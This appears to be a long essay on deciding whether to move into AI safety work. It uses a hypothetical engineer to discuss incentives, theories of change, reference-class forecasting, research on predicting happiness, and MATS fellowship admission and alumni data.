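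Alice faces both kinds. Changing jobs will affect whom she meets on the train and, eventually, who is born, and on Greaves's view she can ignore those effects. Her tests might also give managers false confidence. She can't dismiss that possibility or simply assign it a probability of 50 percent, because she knows how it could happen and can find evidence about it.

Cluelessness does not favour staying where she is either, because her present job and her donations also have distant effects, and she knows no more about those. She can look for specific ways each option could backfire and see whether she can prevent any of them. For example, she might insist that every test report list the abilities the test could not have detected.

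### Careers that depend on the risk

Someone could in principle notice and correct all these problems, but may have reasons not to look for them. In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, Alexey Guzey argues that people who have built a career on one risk lose it if the risk goes away, so they need the risk to persist, or at least to believe in it. He cites the writer Patrick McKenzie's remark that you should give someone a problem as a project if you want it solved and as a job if you don't.

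Guzey's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI research, who would lose much of his standing if AI turned out not to be an existential danger. Guzey contrasts him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about AI risk but didn't build his career around it. According to Guzey, Bostrom now considers the risk overblown. Two people are little evidence, and Bostrom may have changed his mind for unrelated reasons.

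Guzey also gives the counterexample of a giant asteroid due to hit Earth in ten years. He thinks working on it would be amazing, because people would deal with a concrete problem and then move on. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years may believe they are in the same position. The important difference is that astronomers could track the asteroid, and everyone would know when it had missed. Workers in the smallpox programme eliminated the disease their jobs depended on, helped by case counts that showed how much was left. AI safety has no such count, so people could go on believing the work is necessary after it no longer is.

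But an employee with shares in an AI company has at least as strong an incentive to think the risk is small, and neither person's motives show who is right. Guzey adds that talented people could have been curing diseases or making art, but that loss matters only if the risk is smaller than they think, which is the point in dispute. His argument is more useful as a warning about timing. If Alice decided next year that the tests were useless, she could go back to ordinary software engineering. After ten years, with a reputation and friends in the field, she would find that conclusion much harder to accept.

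The wish to be important can distort judgement as much as the wish to keep a job. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes how this happened among alignment researchers, who try to make AIs act as their developers intend. Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. A popular argument there was that if progress is slow now while unused computing power builds up (an "overhang"), a later discovery could cause a sudden and dangerous leap, so faster progress today is safer. According to Ngo, people used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time they assumed that something else would limit progress later, and they ended up with an argument for speeding up nearly everything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also warned of an overhang of computing power, but Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories,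 which would add to it.

People who hold back from advancing AI capabilities get fewer rewards. A commenter on Ngo's post recalled a research retreat in early 2023 at which the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable. They wrote none of it up, got almost no credit for that, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another commenter claimed they could earn ten times as much working on AI capabilities but had declined because they didn't want to die. Decisions like these don't produce publications, so a newcomer looking for successful people to learn from is more likely to find those who chose to advance capabilities.

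### Theories taken on trust

Newcomers usually borrow their theory of change from others, often along with its errors. When Ngo was considering AI safety, he accepted several arguments that he now thinks are false, without examining them closely enough to notice a problem. He had already endorsed earning to give without considering that large donors might bring in billions, which they did. He had read that AI safety lacked talent, so he expected to get in easily and felt disillusioned when people sensibly advised him to get a PhD first. He also assumed that the field would make more sense from the inside, but after two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team, he still saw unresolved questions and some mistakes in its founding premises.

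Everyone has to rely on other people's judgment for some things. Alice cannot personally check what is known about pathogens, how AI models acquire abilities, and what company boards do under pressure. Relying on others is reasonable if they reached their views separately. But if five advisers were all convinced by the same essay, she has heard the same argument five times. She can find out whether this happened by asking each adviser what persuaded them and what would change their mind. The comforting arithmetic about 10,000 people fails because they didn't reach their views separately either.

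Ngo proposes that people publicly state the cruxes of their decisions, the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. They would later either admit that events had disproved a crux or explain why they no longer rely on it. Alice might write that she is joining the team because she expects companies to delay releases after bad results, and that she will reconsider if three in a row do not. Even if she borrowed the belief from someone else, she would have a way to discover that it was wrong.

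He also suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others, because some will copy them and some will reason the same way independently. If a hundred safety-minded engineers each join an AI company because one more makes little difference to its speed, together they could make a large difference. Ngo admits that the rule is blunt and will sometimes make people pass up good opportunities. It seems most useful when the argument for a job depends on the claim that somebody else would do the harmful part anyway.

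### How earlier theories of change turned out

One of the oldest theories of change for AI risk belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. MIRI concluded that nobody was likely to make an AGI safe without understanding intelligence much more deeply. As Ngo understands it, MIRI used this to justify trying to build one itself. The plan was for a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, to build an AI that would improve itself and remain friendly to humanity. Wei Dai, who took part in the early online discussions, has criticised the plan as a serious strategic error.

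Dai and Ngo disagree about how long MIRI held the plan. Dai thinks it still did in 2016, citing statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and what a former employee said later. Ngo asked for a source. He also thinks the plan deserves credit because its first step was theoretical research, which would do little damage if it failed. Ngo now does this kind of research, so he has a stake in that judgment.

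Whatever MIRI intended in 2016, the idea of failing gracefully is useful for judging each step of a chain separately. If the testing team turns Alice down, she loses some savings, but if she writes a misleading test, the harm falls on other people. A plan that fails gracefully at its first step can still be dangerous if that step succeeds, as it would have been if a small group had really learned how to build AGI.

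Warning influential people about AI had more visible consequences. Those who gave the warnings hoped that capable people who understood the danger would help prevent it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund later backed the company. Guzey reports that Altman said Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by inspiring Altman to start OpenAI. When Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, he wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

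In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat for Karnofsky. The grant was 3 percent of the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but OpenAI reportedly received only about $133 million in donations, which makes the grant more than a fifth of the total. Open Philanthropy had expected to be a minor contributor, and an estimate of the grant's effects based on the 3 percent share would have been far too low.

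At the companies, several safety researchers worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind people prefer. The researchers justified it as a first step towards supervising AIs more capable than humans. According to Ngo, the later steps mostly never happened, but the first was a commercial success. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI used the technique in ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

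Ngo and Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the technique, disagree about how much difference the researchers made. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, pointing to the raters' preferences, but even he is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. He is more confident that a community that set out to advance safety faster than capabilities did the opposite, and that it has held nobody accountable. He has outcome evidence that the community failed at an intermediate goal, but no measurement of what happened to the risk.

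*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, asks what else the community could have done. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, never accepted the community's arguments. In July 2024 a freely available model from Meta, Facebook's parent company, scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a capabilities index, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to slow down would have had to include these rivals or somehow hold them back. According to the post, the community probably lacked the power to do either.

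That makes it more believable that somebody else would have built these systems eventually. But it is a weaker defence of each early decision because, as Ngo observes, the "someone else" was often another researcher who wanted to make AI safe and was making the same excuse. The competitors that existed in 2024 might also have been less advanced if the first three companies had moved more slowly.

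### Correct forecasts and correct plans

People who worried about AI early foresaw much of what happened, which is a strong answer to anyone who dismisses their judgement. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was dismayed to find most people talking about AI. In an article for Vox, Matthews expressed the fear that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the poorest people in the world. OpenAI had not yet started, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Eleven years later Matthews, who now works at Coefficient Giving, calls that judgement extremely wrong. The people Matthews met at the conference included Chris Olah, who more or less founded a branch of interpretability, and Amanda Askell, who went on to shape the personality of Anthropic's Claude.

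This is good evidence that the group could recognise an important technology early, but much weaker evidence that their work made it safer. One sceptic who accepted the forecast asked what the advocates had changed, since films had popularised the idea of hostile machines decades earlier and AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable. Defenders pointed to better-staffed government institutes and independent evaluators. Those are real achievements, but they are proxies for what the sceptic asked about, which was whether the advocates had lowered the risk.

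Christiano's work shows how the two can come apart in one person's thinking. He argued that developers might reach AGI by enlarging existing methods, without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. Ngo thinks events have vindicated both predictions. Yet Ngo argues that people then took the accuracy of the forecasts as support for OpenAI's strategy, which did not follow from them. (Not every forecast in this group was right, either. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who saw early how far larger models would go, expected AGI to have arrived by now.)

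A plan needs both a forecast of what is likely to happen and an estimate of how an action would change it. An accurate forecast can even make a plan more dangerous, because someone who correctly predicts that larger language models will be powerful knows what to build as well as what to study. When an experienced adviser tells Alice that AI will transform the economy within five years, the adviser's past predictions are a good reason to listen, but they don't show that Alice's testing team would change what companies do. To judge that, she would want to know how often the adviser's earlier suggestions led to the changes the adviser promised.

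### Is changing strategy a sign of failure?

Segerie changed strategy about a dozen times in four years and felt confident each time. That looks like too many changes, since Camuffo and colleagues linked better business results to one or two radical changes, but Segerie may be counting smaller ones.

The reasons for these changes matter more than their number. Two years before looking back on them, Segerie had argued publicly that testing AI models might do more harm than good, because no outside test had ever forced a company to do anything and companies could use the tests to appear safe. Then the European Union's AI Act introduced legal limits, which gave test results some force, at least on paper. Segerie's organisation now carries out tests for the Act. This change of mind counts as learning, because Segerie had identified the weak step in a theory of change and revised the conclusion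 when that step changed. It is directly relevant to Alice's fourth row, the chance that a company delays a release after a bad result.

The change of mind about interpretability is different because it came from discovering an old mistake. Nothing new had happened in the world when Segerie failed to answer the question in Paris, and anybody could have asked it on the first day. Segerie learned from it, but had already recommended the work for months, a failure that ten minutes of backward reasoning might have prevented. A third kind of change, following whatever people in the field are excited about, would involve neither learning nor discovering an old mistake.

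It can be hard to tell from the outside whether someone changed plans because of new information or because of a flaw they could have noticed at the start. Memory also tends to make past changes seem better reasoned than they were. If Alice writes a dated note of why she chose a job, she can check when she leaves whether she could have known her reason for leaving at the start. Segerie still thinks people have to commit to a plan and pursue it with conviction, but recommends setting regular times to try to destroy one's own argument. Segerie has abandoned a dozen strategies. If each felt sound when Segerie adopted it, that feeling is poor evidence that the current strategy will last, and Alice should not put much weight on it in her own case either.

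## How to reason from what happened to others

Since Alice can't rely much on how sound her plan feels, she could look at what happened to people who made a similar move. Suppose she finds 30 senior software engineers who tried to get into AI safety, and 12 of them had paid work in the field within six months. The 30 engineers are a reference class, a group of past cases she treats as similar enough to her own to base a prediction on. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the class, here 40 percent. In her chain she gave herself a 50 percent chance of getting a job before her savings ran out, so she now needs a reason to think her chances are better than theirs were.

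### Building the list

Alice has to choose people by their situation before they tried to change careers. If she asks the ten engineers on the testing team how their search went, all ten will describe a success, because nobody who failed is on the team. A better source is a list made at the start, such as everyone who took the same introductory course in a given year. She can follow up with each person on it, including those who gave up and went back to their old work.

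The people who gave up are the hardest to reach. If Alice traced only 20 of the 30 engineers, and all 12 who found work were among them, she would calculate a success rate of 60 percent. She can instead calculate the rate twice, counting the missing ten first as failures and then as successes, which gives a range of 40 to 73 percent.

Alice also needs to record several outcomes for each person. An engineer who found a job in two months may have quit from exhaustion a year later, and one who never found a safety job may be happily donating more than before. She should decide what to ask before she talks to anyone, or she may mainly notice the answers she hoped for.

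Alice then adjusts for the ways she differs from the group. In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. You should start with the average for women in her city, then raise your guess if you learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. Alice might raise her estimate above 40 percent because she has worked on machine learning systems and few of the 30 had. But she should look equally hard for reasons to lower it, such as having less money saved than most of them.

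This differs from copying famous successes. A newcomer who admires Chris Olah can find out what he did, but not how many others did much the same without succeeding.

Reasoning from what happened to others also differs from taking advice. When an adviser tells Alice to move, the recommendation mixes what the adviser has seen with the adviser's theory of change, and she can't separate the two. She would learn more by asking what happened to the last ten engineers who came for advice.

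### The inside view and the outside view

Alice needs this list only if her own forecast is worse than one based on what happened to other people. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a well-known case of forecasting, which is reproduced in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

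Kahneman then asked a member of the team, an expert in curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought their own team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team ignored this forecast and finished about eight years later.

Kahneman and Lovallo call a forecast based on the details of one's own plan the inside view, and one based on similar past cases the outside view. The expert knew about the other teams, yet still wrote down a figure in the same range as everyone else's. So Alice should be careful how she questions experienced people. If she asks how long her search will take, they may give her an inside view of her plan, even though they could tell her about a dozen other searches.

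One story proves little, and Kahneman later called the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke. He claims that a properly chosen reference class will usually show roughly where the answer lies. Large building projects provide broader evidence. *The outside view*, a set of course notes, reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 percent. The notes also describe how the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's database of past projects has informed decisions on the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail.

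Rail promoters have a motive to exaggerate, because they might lose the project if their forecast is pessimistic. Alice would mislead only herself, so her error may be smaller. But she has less evidence to use, since a planner can look up hundreds of finished railways and nobody keeps a similar record of career changes.

### Predicting how a job will feel

Alice also has to predict whether she would like the work. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews research on how well people predict their own feelings. People are good at telling whether an event will feel pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* gives a career setback as an example, and Time quotes researchers who say people also overestimate how unhappy they would be if they missed a promotion. Rejection by the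 testing team would surely hurt Alice, but probably not for as long as she expects.

One cause is that people concentrate on whatever they are asked to imagine and forget the rest of their lives. Another is that they concentrate on whatever differs most between the options. In one study that the Happier Lives Institute describes, university students were about to be randomly assigned rooms for the next three years. They expected the buildings, which varied a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social life, which varied less. When researchers asked them directly, the same students said social life mattered more. Alice could make this mistake when comparing two jobs if she thinks mostly about their missions, which differ obviously, and hardly thinks about who her manager would be.

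People do not always overestimate how strongly they will feel about an event. Americans predicted the strength of their feelings about the September 11 attacks very accurately, up to seven years ahead. People are more likely to underestimate their feelings about events that seem minor or far off. A small daily irritation in a job that Alice would start next year might therefore bother her more than she expects.

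### Asking someone who has been there

Even if people predict badly, other people's experience may not help them. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested whether it does in two experiments on undergraduates. In the first, women each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, some predicted how much they would enjoy the date from the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others based their prediction only on how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, each woman also saw the information she had not been given, so all of them went into the date knowing the same things.

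The stranger's rating halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Three quarters of the women still believed that the profile and photograph would have helped more. The experiment was small, with 33 women according to National Geographic and 25 according to the paper's abstract. The difference is probably the eight women who supplied the first ratings.

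In the other experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and were told that a peer would use it to classify their personality. Half read full descriptions of three personality types and predicted how they would feel about being given each one. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one student had felt on receiving the worst classification. The researchers then gave everybody the worst one, whose description included relationships that end because the partner finds somebody more suitable. Students who knew only the other student's reaction made predictions with 63 percent less error than students who had read the descriptions.

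Gilbert calls this use of other people surrogation. An earlier experiment he ran with Norwick and Wilson suggests why it works. People who knew which prize they were about to win predicted their feelings badly because they overlooked a tedious task that came with it. Those who had only a previous winner's report predicted accurately, since the winner had done the task too. Similarly, an engineer who already tests AI models has sat through the meetings and rewritten the funding applications, so her report of how she feels reflects those parts of the job.

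Careers differ a lot from speed dates, however. The women reacted to the same man within five minutes, whereas two engineers on one team may have different managers, and their feelings may change over several years. People also differ more about jobs than Gilbert's general case for surrogation suggests. He predicts in Harvard Magazine that two random people who ranked all human experiences from best to worst would agree on 99 percent of the order. But most of that agreement would be about things like preferring a good meal to a broken leg. Alice is comparing two decent jobs that would be close together on anybody's list, so people could easily disagree about which is better. Gilbert accepts that surrogation works poorly where reactions vary widely.

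Someone considering a job can ask several people who do it how satisfied they are, to see whether their answers agree. If eight engineers rate the work at 6 or 7 out of 10, she should probably expect something similar. If their ratings run from 2 to 10, the average is a poor guide, and she needs to find out what the satisfied ones have in common.

Alice will also have trouble using the answers. In Gilbert's experiments, people who relied on a stranger's report had no other information, but Alice already knows a lot about the job. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, examined what people do when they have both a report and knowledge of their own. They asked students to imagine living with kidney disease for a year and to predict their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Patients had reported an average of 6.5.

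| What the students knew | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| A description of the disease | 3.83 |
| The description and the patients' average | 4.36 |
| Only the patients' average, for an unnamed condition | 5.69 |

Knowing only the patients' average closed about 70 percent of the gap between what the students imagined and what the patients reported. When students also had the description, knowing the average closed only 20 percent. In a related study, Walsh and Ayton told some participants that the figure came from 1,000 patients instead of ten, but this didn't change how much they relied on the figure.

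The students never had the disease, so Walsh and Ayton could compare the students' predictions only with the patients' reports, and some students might really have been less happy than the patients. Still, people seem to assume they are exceptions even when they know almost nothing about the other group. Walsh and Ayton suggest that job applicants would benefit from knowing how happy a company's employees are. Alice could write down the engineers' average before she thinks about her own case, then name a specific difference for each point she moves away from it.

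She should also ask engineers how they feel now and rely less on how they remember feeling. The Happier Lives Institute describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by 25 points out of 100. A year after the operation, they reported a gain of 15 and remembered their life before it as much worse than they had rated it at the time. Engineers who have moved may misremember their old jobs in the same way, which would make the move look better than it was.

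### What a coin toss can say about quitting

Even accurate reports of happiness can mislead Alice, because people who leave their jobs differ from people who stay. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem by inviting undecided people to let a coin toss decide. Over about a year, his website recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. He surveyed people two and six months later.

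After six months, people who had quit were 1.9 points happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. That might only be because people with good prospects are more willing to resign. So Levitt also compared everyone whose coin came up "quit" with everyone whose coin came up "stay". Chance had divided these groups, so they should otherwise have been alike.

People whose coin toss came up "quit" were only 7 percentage points more likely to have quit after six months, and Levitt's estimates imply that they were about 0.36 points happier on average. If the toss affected happiness only by changing who quit, the whole difference must come from the 7 percent whose decision it changed. Dividing the difference by that share gives an average gain of about 5.2 points for those people.

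A gain of 5.2 points would take someone from misery to near the top of the scale, and it is hard to believe that resigning typically does that. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 9.7 points, because dividing by 0.07 multiplies any chance difference between the groups by 14. The estimate after two months was 0.9 points, with an interval that included substantial harm. Levitt also does not report a clear effect of quitting a job on whether people thought they had decided correctly or felt better off than six months before.

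Levitt has firmer evidence about major decisions taken together, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or going back to school. People who made such a change because of the coin toss were about 2.2 points happier after six months (interval roughly 0.9 to 3.4). But the participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many had heard of the site through Levitt's Freakonomics podcast and blog. Many never answered the second survey. Levitt acknowledges these limits but doubts that they greatly distort the estimated effect on happiness.

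In the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends choosing change whenever one cannot decide. 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* applies this advice to careers, saying that people who are genuinely unsure whether to quit probably should. The study gives Alice a modest reason to move if she is torn, but it gives the same reason to an AI safety researcher who is torn about leaving the field, because Levitt did not ask where people went. His last survey came six months after the coin toss, when Alice's savings would run out.

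People in the study also predicted their own behaviour poorly. Among those who had said they were certain to make a change, fewer than half had made it after two months if the coin toss came out against it, and about a fifth had not made it even when the toss came out in favour. Most of these decisions were less serious than resigning, and people's predictions were better for the serious ones. Even so, if Alice promises herself to go back to ordinary engineering after four months without an offer, she would be wise to tell a friend who will hold her to it.

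### Working where the world corrects mistakes

An older, stronger argument from LessWrong is that people should avoid work on existential risk unless they can get feedback from the real world. One commenter there argued that experience keeps beliefs about everyday matters fairly accurate, but nothing corrects beliefs about distant and abstract ones. Wrong beliefs about the distant future usually do no harm because people don't act on them, but someone who resigns because of an argument about human extinction is acting on a belief about the distant future. The commenter thought it better to do a little good in work where people can see their mistakes than to risk doing a lot of harm without noticing.

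The commenter also claimed that abstract beliefs of this kind, outside fields such as physics, are usually less accurate than chance. Another person objected that this was an overstatement and that the commenter's conclusion seemed to depend on it. The objection looks right, since the people Dylan Matthews met in 2015 had abstract beliefs about AI that turned out well, although they learned this only because the technology arrived.

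A different commenter valued feedback because it makes people work harder and improve faster. On this view, someone worried about asteroids should help launch satellites that track them rather than write papers about how frightening asteroids are. The commenter accepted that someone might still devote themselves to a problem nobody else was working on. Alice could get feedback in AI safety by choosing a team that publishes each warning it gives a company and what the company did next. She still wouldn't see the risk fall, but she could find out if companies were ignoring the warnings.

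Peter Hurford, who defended earning to give, once made a related case against causes without proven results, citing estimates that did not hold up when GiveWell examined them. One published estimate put the cost of gaining a year of healthy life by treating children for worms at $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the figure rose to $326.43. VillageReach, the charity behind Julia Wise's figure of $800 per life, had been GiveWell's top recommendation, but after more investigation GiveWell was unsure whether the charity had achieved anything. Hurford argued that if estimates can be this wrong where people can count children and doses, nobody should trust looser estimates about the far future.

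Errors of this kind also tend to make the chosen project look better than it is, because people choose the option with the best figures, and those figures are often the best partly because of errors in its favour. If Alice compares ten jobs and picks the one with the highest estimated impact, she should expect its true impact to be lower than the estimate, especially if the estimate is mostly guesswork.

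But she cannot tell from the argument how much lower. A career in AI safety could be worth a hundredth of what its supporters think and still do more good than a proven charity, or it could be worth nothing. Somebody had to try every proven programme before there was evidence that it worked. Hurford made an exception for spending that would teach donors something, and Alice could make a similar one for a three-month trial of the work. Hurford has since become more supportive of work on existential risk and now runs IAPS, an AI policy think tank. That does not refute the earlier argument, which still applies to anyone who treats a rough estimate as a measurement.

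### One engineer in three classes

If Alice accepts that she should start from a base rate, she still has to decide which group's rate to use. She fits into three groups: senior engineers trying to enter AI safety, people who live on six months' savings while changing fields, and applicants to safety teams. The invented figures below show how often people in each group found work in their new field within six months. In the last column, each base rate replaces her guess of 50 percent for the first step of her chain. This assumes that any safety team would be as good as the one she has in mind.

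| Reference class | Found work | Base rate | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior software engineers who tried to enter AI safety | 12 of 30 | 40% | 1.44% |
| People who quit with six months' savings to enter any new field | 60 of 300 | 20% | 0.72% |
| Everyone who applied to AI safety teams in one year | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 0.18% |

Alice had judged her donations to be worth as much as a 1 percent chance of success. She should therefore move if she thinks of herself as a senior engineer, and stay if she thinks of herself as a career changer with limited savings or as one more applicant, even though all three descriptions are true of her.

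Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises most obviously for people who define probability as a frequency, since they have to say which frequency they mean. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So Alice can't avoid the problem by saying that her 50 percent was only a personal judgement.

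Alice could look for people who belong to more than one class. Perhaps four of the 30 senior engineers had quit with about six months' savings, and one of them found work. That is 25 percent, but with only four people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent. For the 300 career changers, the plausible range is only 16 to 25 percent. The more closely the people in a class resemble Alice, the fewer of them there are, and the wider the plausible range tends to be.

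*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert 2025) distinguishes finding one person's probability from making predictions about many people at once, and argues that scale helps. An organisation that advises thousands of people can check whether about 40 percent of those given a 40 percent chance of success succeeded, then repeat the check for engineers, parents and people with little money. 80,000 Hours could do this if it kept the right records. Alice can't check her own forecast this way, because she will make this move only once.

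She can ask why the three rates differ. The 5 percent might be low because many applicants had never written software, in which case it is weak evidence about her own chances. The 20 percent might be low because some career changers were entering professions such as nursing, where they first had to retrain. If she can explain most of the gap, she has good grounds for staying near 40 percent. But she should choose her classes before she looks at the rates, because it is easy to find a reason to reject an unwelcome number. If she can't explain the gap, she can look for an option that makes sense whichever class is right, such as applying for jobs while keeping her current one.

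### What the records leave out

The most serious objection to the method is that nobody can observe a reduction in existential risk. If all 30 engineers answer Alice's questions and she picks the path with the best results, she will pick the one that was best for the engineers. Their answers would not help her distinguish a pleasant job that achieves nothing from one that prevents a disaster.

The evidence available to Kahneman's curriculum team had a similar gap. The expert's cases gave the team a good idea of when it would finish, but not of whether any school would use the curriculum or whether the eight years of work would be worthwhile. A commenter on the forum post reports that the course apparently "never saw daylight".

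Counting how many companies used each engineer's tests would not supply the missing information, since a popular test can be useless. Alice may mistakenly treat an unmeasured effect as zero and choose the safer, better documented career for that reason. She could also assume that the effect must be enormous, and then nothing she learned about the 30 engineers would change her mind.

The personal results still matter for impact, because people who are miserable tend to leave. Suppose engineers who like testing AI models stay for five years and those who dislike it leave after one. If each year of the work does the same amount of good, those who stay do five times as much, and Alice can use that comparison without knowing how much good a year does. But if the tests mostly give managers false confidence, engineers do more harm the longer they stay.

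## What became of people who entered the field

Alice wants a list of senior engineers who tried to enter AI safety and how each fared, but none seems to exist. The best substitutes are fellowship records, which show who applied, who got in and sometimes where people went afterwards. MATS has published unusually detailed records. In May 2026 it reviewed five cohorts of applications, along with mentors' evaluations, publications and an alumni survey, to improve how it chooses fellows.

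### Getting in

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. MATS (2026) made offers to about 120 of them, or 5.5 percent, and put about 63 more on a waiting list. Competition has grown quickly. Three cohorts earlier, only 878 people applied, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*.

Persistent applicants have better odds than 5.5 percent. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 people, about 26 percent of the pool, said they had applied before. They did better than newcomers, mostly at the early stages. They may have improved, or perhaps only those who had come close applied again. Someone who applied to three cohorts with an independent 5.5 percent chance each time would have about a 15 percent chance of getting in at least once. But the chances are probably not independent, because the reasons for one rejection may still apply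 the next time.

According to an application guide from MATS (2026), applications closed on 18 January, decisions came between mid-March and early April, and the programme began in June. If Alice had resigned on the day of the deadline, she would have used about four and a half months of her six months' savings before the programme started. Most people finish the application in an hour or two, so she doesn't need to resign first.

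Alice could also skip fellowships and apply for jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment in it. One organisation had received 670 applications for one post. A hiring manager said each round usually brought at least 20 people who looked ready to advance. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Alice's savings would have run out before eight months had passed.

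These are individual accounts. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on how the field finds and hires people, so the interviews probably missed many who had found work quickly. The figure of 670 applications also makes the odds look worse than they are, because the same people apply for many posts. If everyone applied for 20 posts with 670 applicants each, the average person would have about a 3 percent chance of getting one.

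At the end of 2025, MATS asked 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders why hiring is so selective in a field whose organisations keep asking for more people. They mainly attributed it to a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. Organisations that cannot train anybody look for people who need little supervision, and they trust a reference from a respected colleague more than credentials or an interview. A fellowship helps applicants because a mentor watches them work for months.

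Some of this favours Alice. Interviewees said that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. She has some reason to think her chances are better than the average applicant's, though many of her competitors also have long careers. Interviewees also predicted which skills organisations will want in a few years. MATS published a similar report in 2024 but has not formally checked how accurate it was.

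### What alumni reported

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those who replied, 78 percent were doing alignment work, with 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent doing independent research. One respondent worked on making AI more capable.

The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni. Of the 72 who replied, 56 were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni also depends on what the roughly 85 who did not reply were doing.

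| Share of the 85 non-respondents doing alignment work | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half the respondents' rate (39%) | 57% |
| The respondents' rate (78%) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule either out. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share is more likely to be below 78 percent than above it. Independent research may be a funded project or a stopgap between applications. If Alice excludes it and counts only jobs and internships, the range falls to 22 to 76 percent.

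The 78 percent also describes only people who had already won a place. An average applicant for the summer 2026 cohort has a 5.5 percent chance of an offer. If that cohort fares like the earlier ones, someone who gets an offer has a 36 to 90 percent chance of doing alignment work, so an average applicant has a 2 to 5 percent chance of getting an offer and then doing such work. Alumni surveys do not cover rejected applicants, who can enter the field in other ways.

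A smaller follow-up gives more detail about people who were having trouble. MATS contacted fellows who had stayed on for a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. Of the 36 fellows in the extension, 18 responded about five months later. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no job. Most of the fellows had hoped to join one of the companies building the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded.

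MATS had selected the three unemployed fellows twice, first for the main programme and then for the extension. With only 18 people, the true unemployment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 41 percent. MATS attributed these cases partly to a lack of backup plans and said it had partly failed to prepare the fellows. Fellows commonly worried that the top companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience. Alice has that, so she may be better placed for those jobs than they were.

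MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The response rate was probably below 30 percent, since MATS put its total at 446 fellows a few months later. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The text and tables of its write-up disagree about where alumni work and what they credit the programme with, so Alice can't use the survey to decide whether fellows gain more from skills or from contacts. Both show that most respondents had published something since the programme, with the tables putting the share at about 64 percent.

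### A check on the survey

In *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, MATS also reports its own record of alumni's publications, which does not depend on who answered the survey. Comparing this record with the survey gives a rough idea of how unusual the respondents were.

Among people from the sixth and seventh cohorts, 39 of 53 survey respondents, or 74 percent, reported a publication. MATS's record lists at least one publication for 113 of 148 people from the same cohorts, or 76 percent. The similar rates are weak evidence that the respondents were representative. But MATS compiled the record some months after the survey, so respondents may have been ahead of the others when they answered. The rates are also poor evidence of whether people who didn't respond still work in the field, because someone can publish the results of a fellowship and then leave.

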